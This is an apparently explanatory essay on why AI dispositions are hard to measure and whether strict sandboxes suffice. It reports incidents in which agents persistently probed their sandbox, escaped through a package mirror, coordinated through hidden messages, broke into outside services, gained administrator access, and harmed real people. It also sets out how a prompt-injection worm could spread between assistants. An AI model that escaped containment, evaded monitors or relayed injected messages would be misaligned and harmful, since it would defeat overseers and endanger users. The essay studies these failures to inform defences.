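f = (1 − s) × q

If the model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, then with s = 0.96, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean that it misbehaved in 25% of the cases where it suspected nothing. This assumption is extreme, because a model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, and Anthropic trains Claude to do that. But we can't tell from the measured rate alone which is true. Test suspicion also undermines the earlier calculation of how many failure-free runs are needed for a given loss, since a run in which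 the model suspects a test may not represent its real work.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it may conclude that nothing it does matters. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of an exercise and attacked them. Some models say that they are in a simulation even during ordinary use, so the same mistake can happen when a customer is using the model. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said that the test wasn't real. A passed test is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

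Records of real work are an alternative to tests, because a model is less likely to treat real work as a test. But someone has to recognise the bad actions in those records. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

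Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a deliberate search can miss cases. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests, and found three. It had missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth case, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Most of those sessions probably gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar, so four in 481 million can't be read as a failure rate.

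### Whether a tight sandbox removes the need for trust

If dispositions are this hard to measure, an operator might prefer a sandbox strict enough that they don't matter. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this idea, but in each case the environment allowed more than the operator wanted:

| | Network access the operator intended | How agents reached outsiders | What could have prevented it |
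|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The open internet | They used the access they had | A short list of permitted sites |
| OpenAI | One service that supplies software packages | They exploited flaws in the service | Repairing the flaws, and a faster response to early signs |
| Anthropic's evaluation partner | None | Someone had misconfigured the environment | Testing the environment before use |

UK AISI's agents never left their sandbox. The Institute had given them internet access so they could download tools, and that access also let them contact strangers. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls. The gym agent's cancellation was also an authority failure.

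The access granted was broader than the task needed, and UK AISI seems to agree. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute has tightened that access and added monitoring during tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

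OpenAI's environment was much more restrictive but still failed to contain its agents. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet in about April. By late May they had found one through the package mirror mentioned earlier, the only outside service they could use. They also divided up the work in messages they left on the mirror. They later broke into Hugging Face to look for material about a test they were taking. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

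People had chances to stop this. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing, and the company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service. Green writes that even then, OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. A well-run sandbox would have held longer. But the agents also spent weeks looking for a way out, which a model with a different disposition wouldn't have done, and few companies can expect to run their sandboxes better than OpenAI. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after another agent reached an outside chatbot.

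A model's disposition still matters in a tight sandbox because it determines how persistently agents test the sandbox's limits. An agent that stops when blocked tests them once, but thousands of agents that keep trying will find any weakness that exists, and engineers have to assume there is one.

Even a flawless sandbox would not prevent the harm that an agent can do through channels its task requires. Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), describes one such danger. OpenAI's test agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of software packages, and instructions that one agent left there changed what others did. Green imagines the same happening among people's personal assistants, connected by email, Slack or shared documents. A planted message could hijack one assistant, which would pass it on to the next, like a computer worm. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models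 will pass on such messages, though Green knew of no case outside tests.

No sandbox can close the channel, because an assistant that can't send messages can't answer its user's mail. It can limit how many messages go out. Suppose each hijacked assistant writes to m others and each message has a chance p of hijacking its reader. The worm grows if

m × p > 1

At the 0.1% rate for Opus 4.7, a worm would spread only if each infected assistant wrote to more than 1,000 others, so a limit of 50 new recipients would easily stop it. But 0.1% is an average over many attacks, and whoever started a worm would choose a message that had already worked. Because many assistants run the same model, that message could be far more likely to work again. Even with that limit, the worm would spread if the message worked on more than one assistant in 50.
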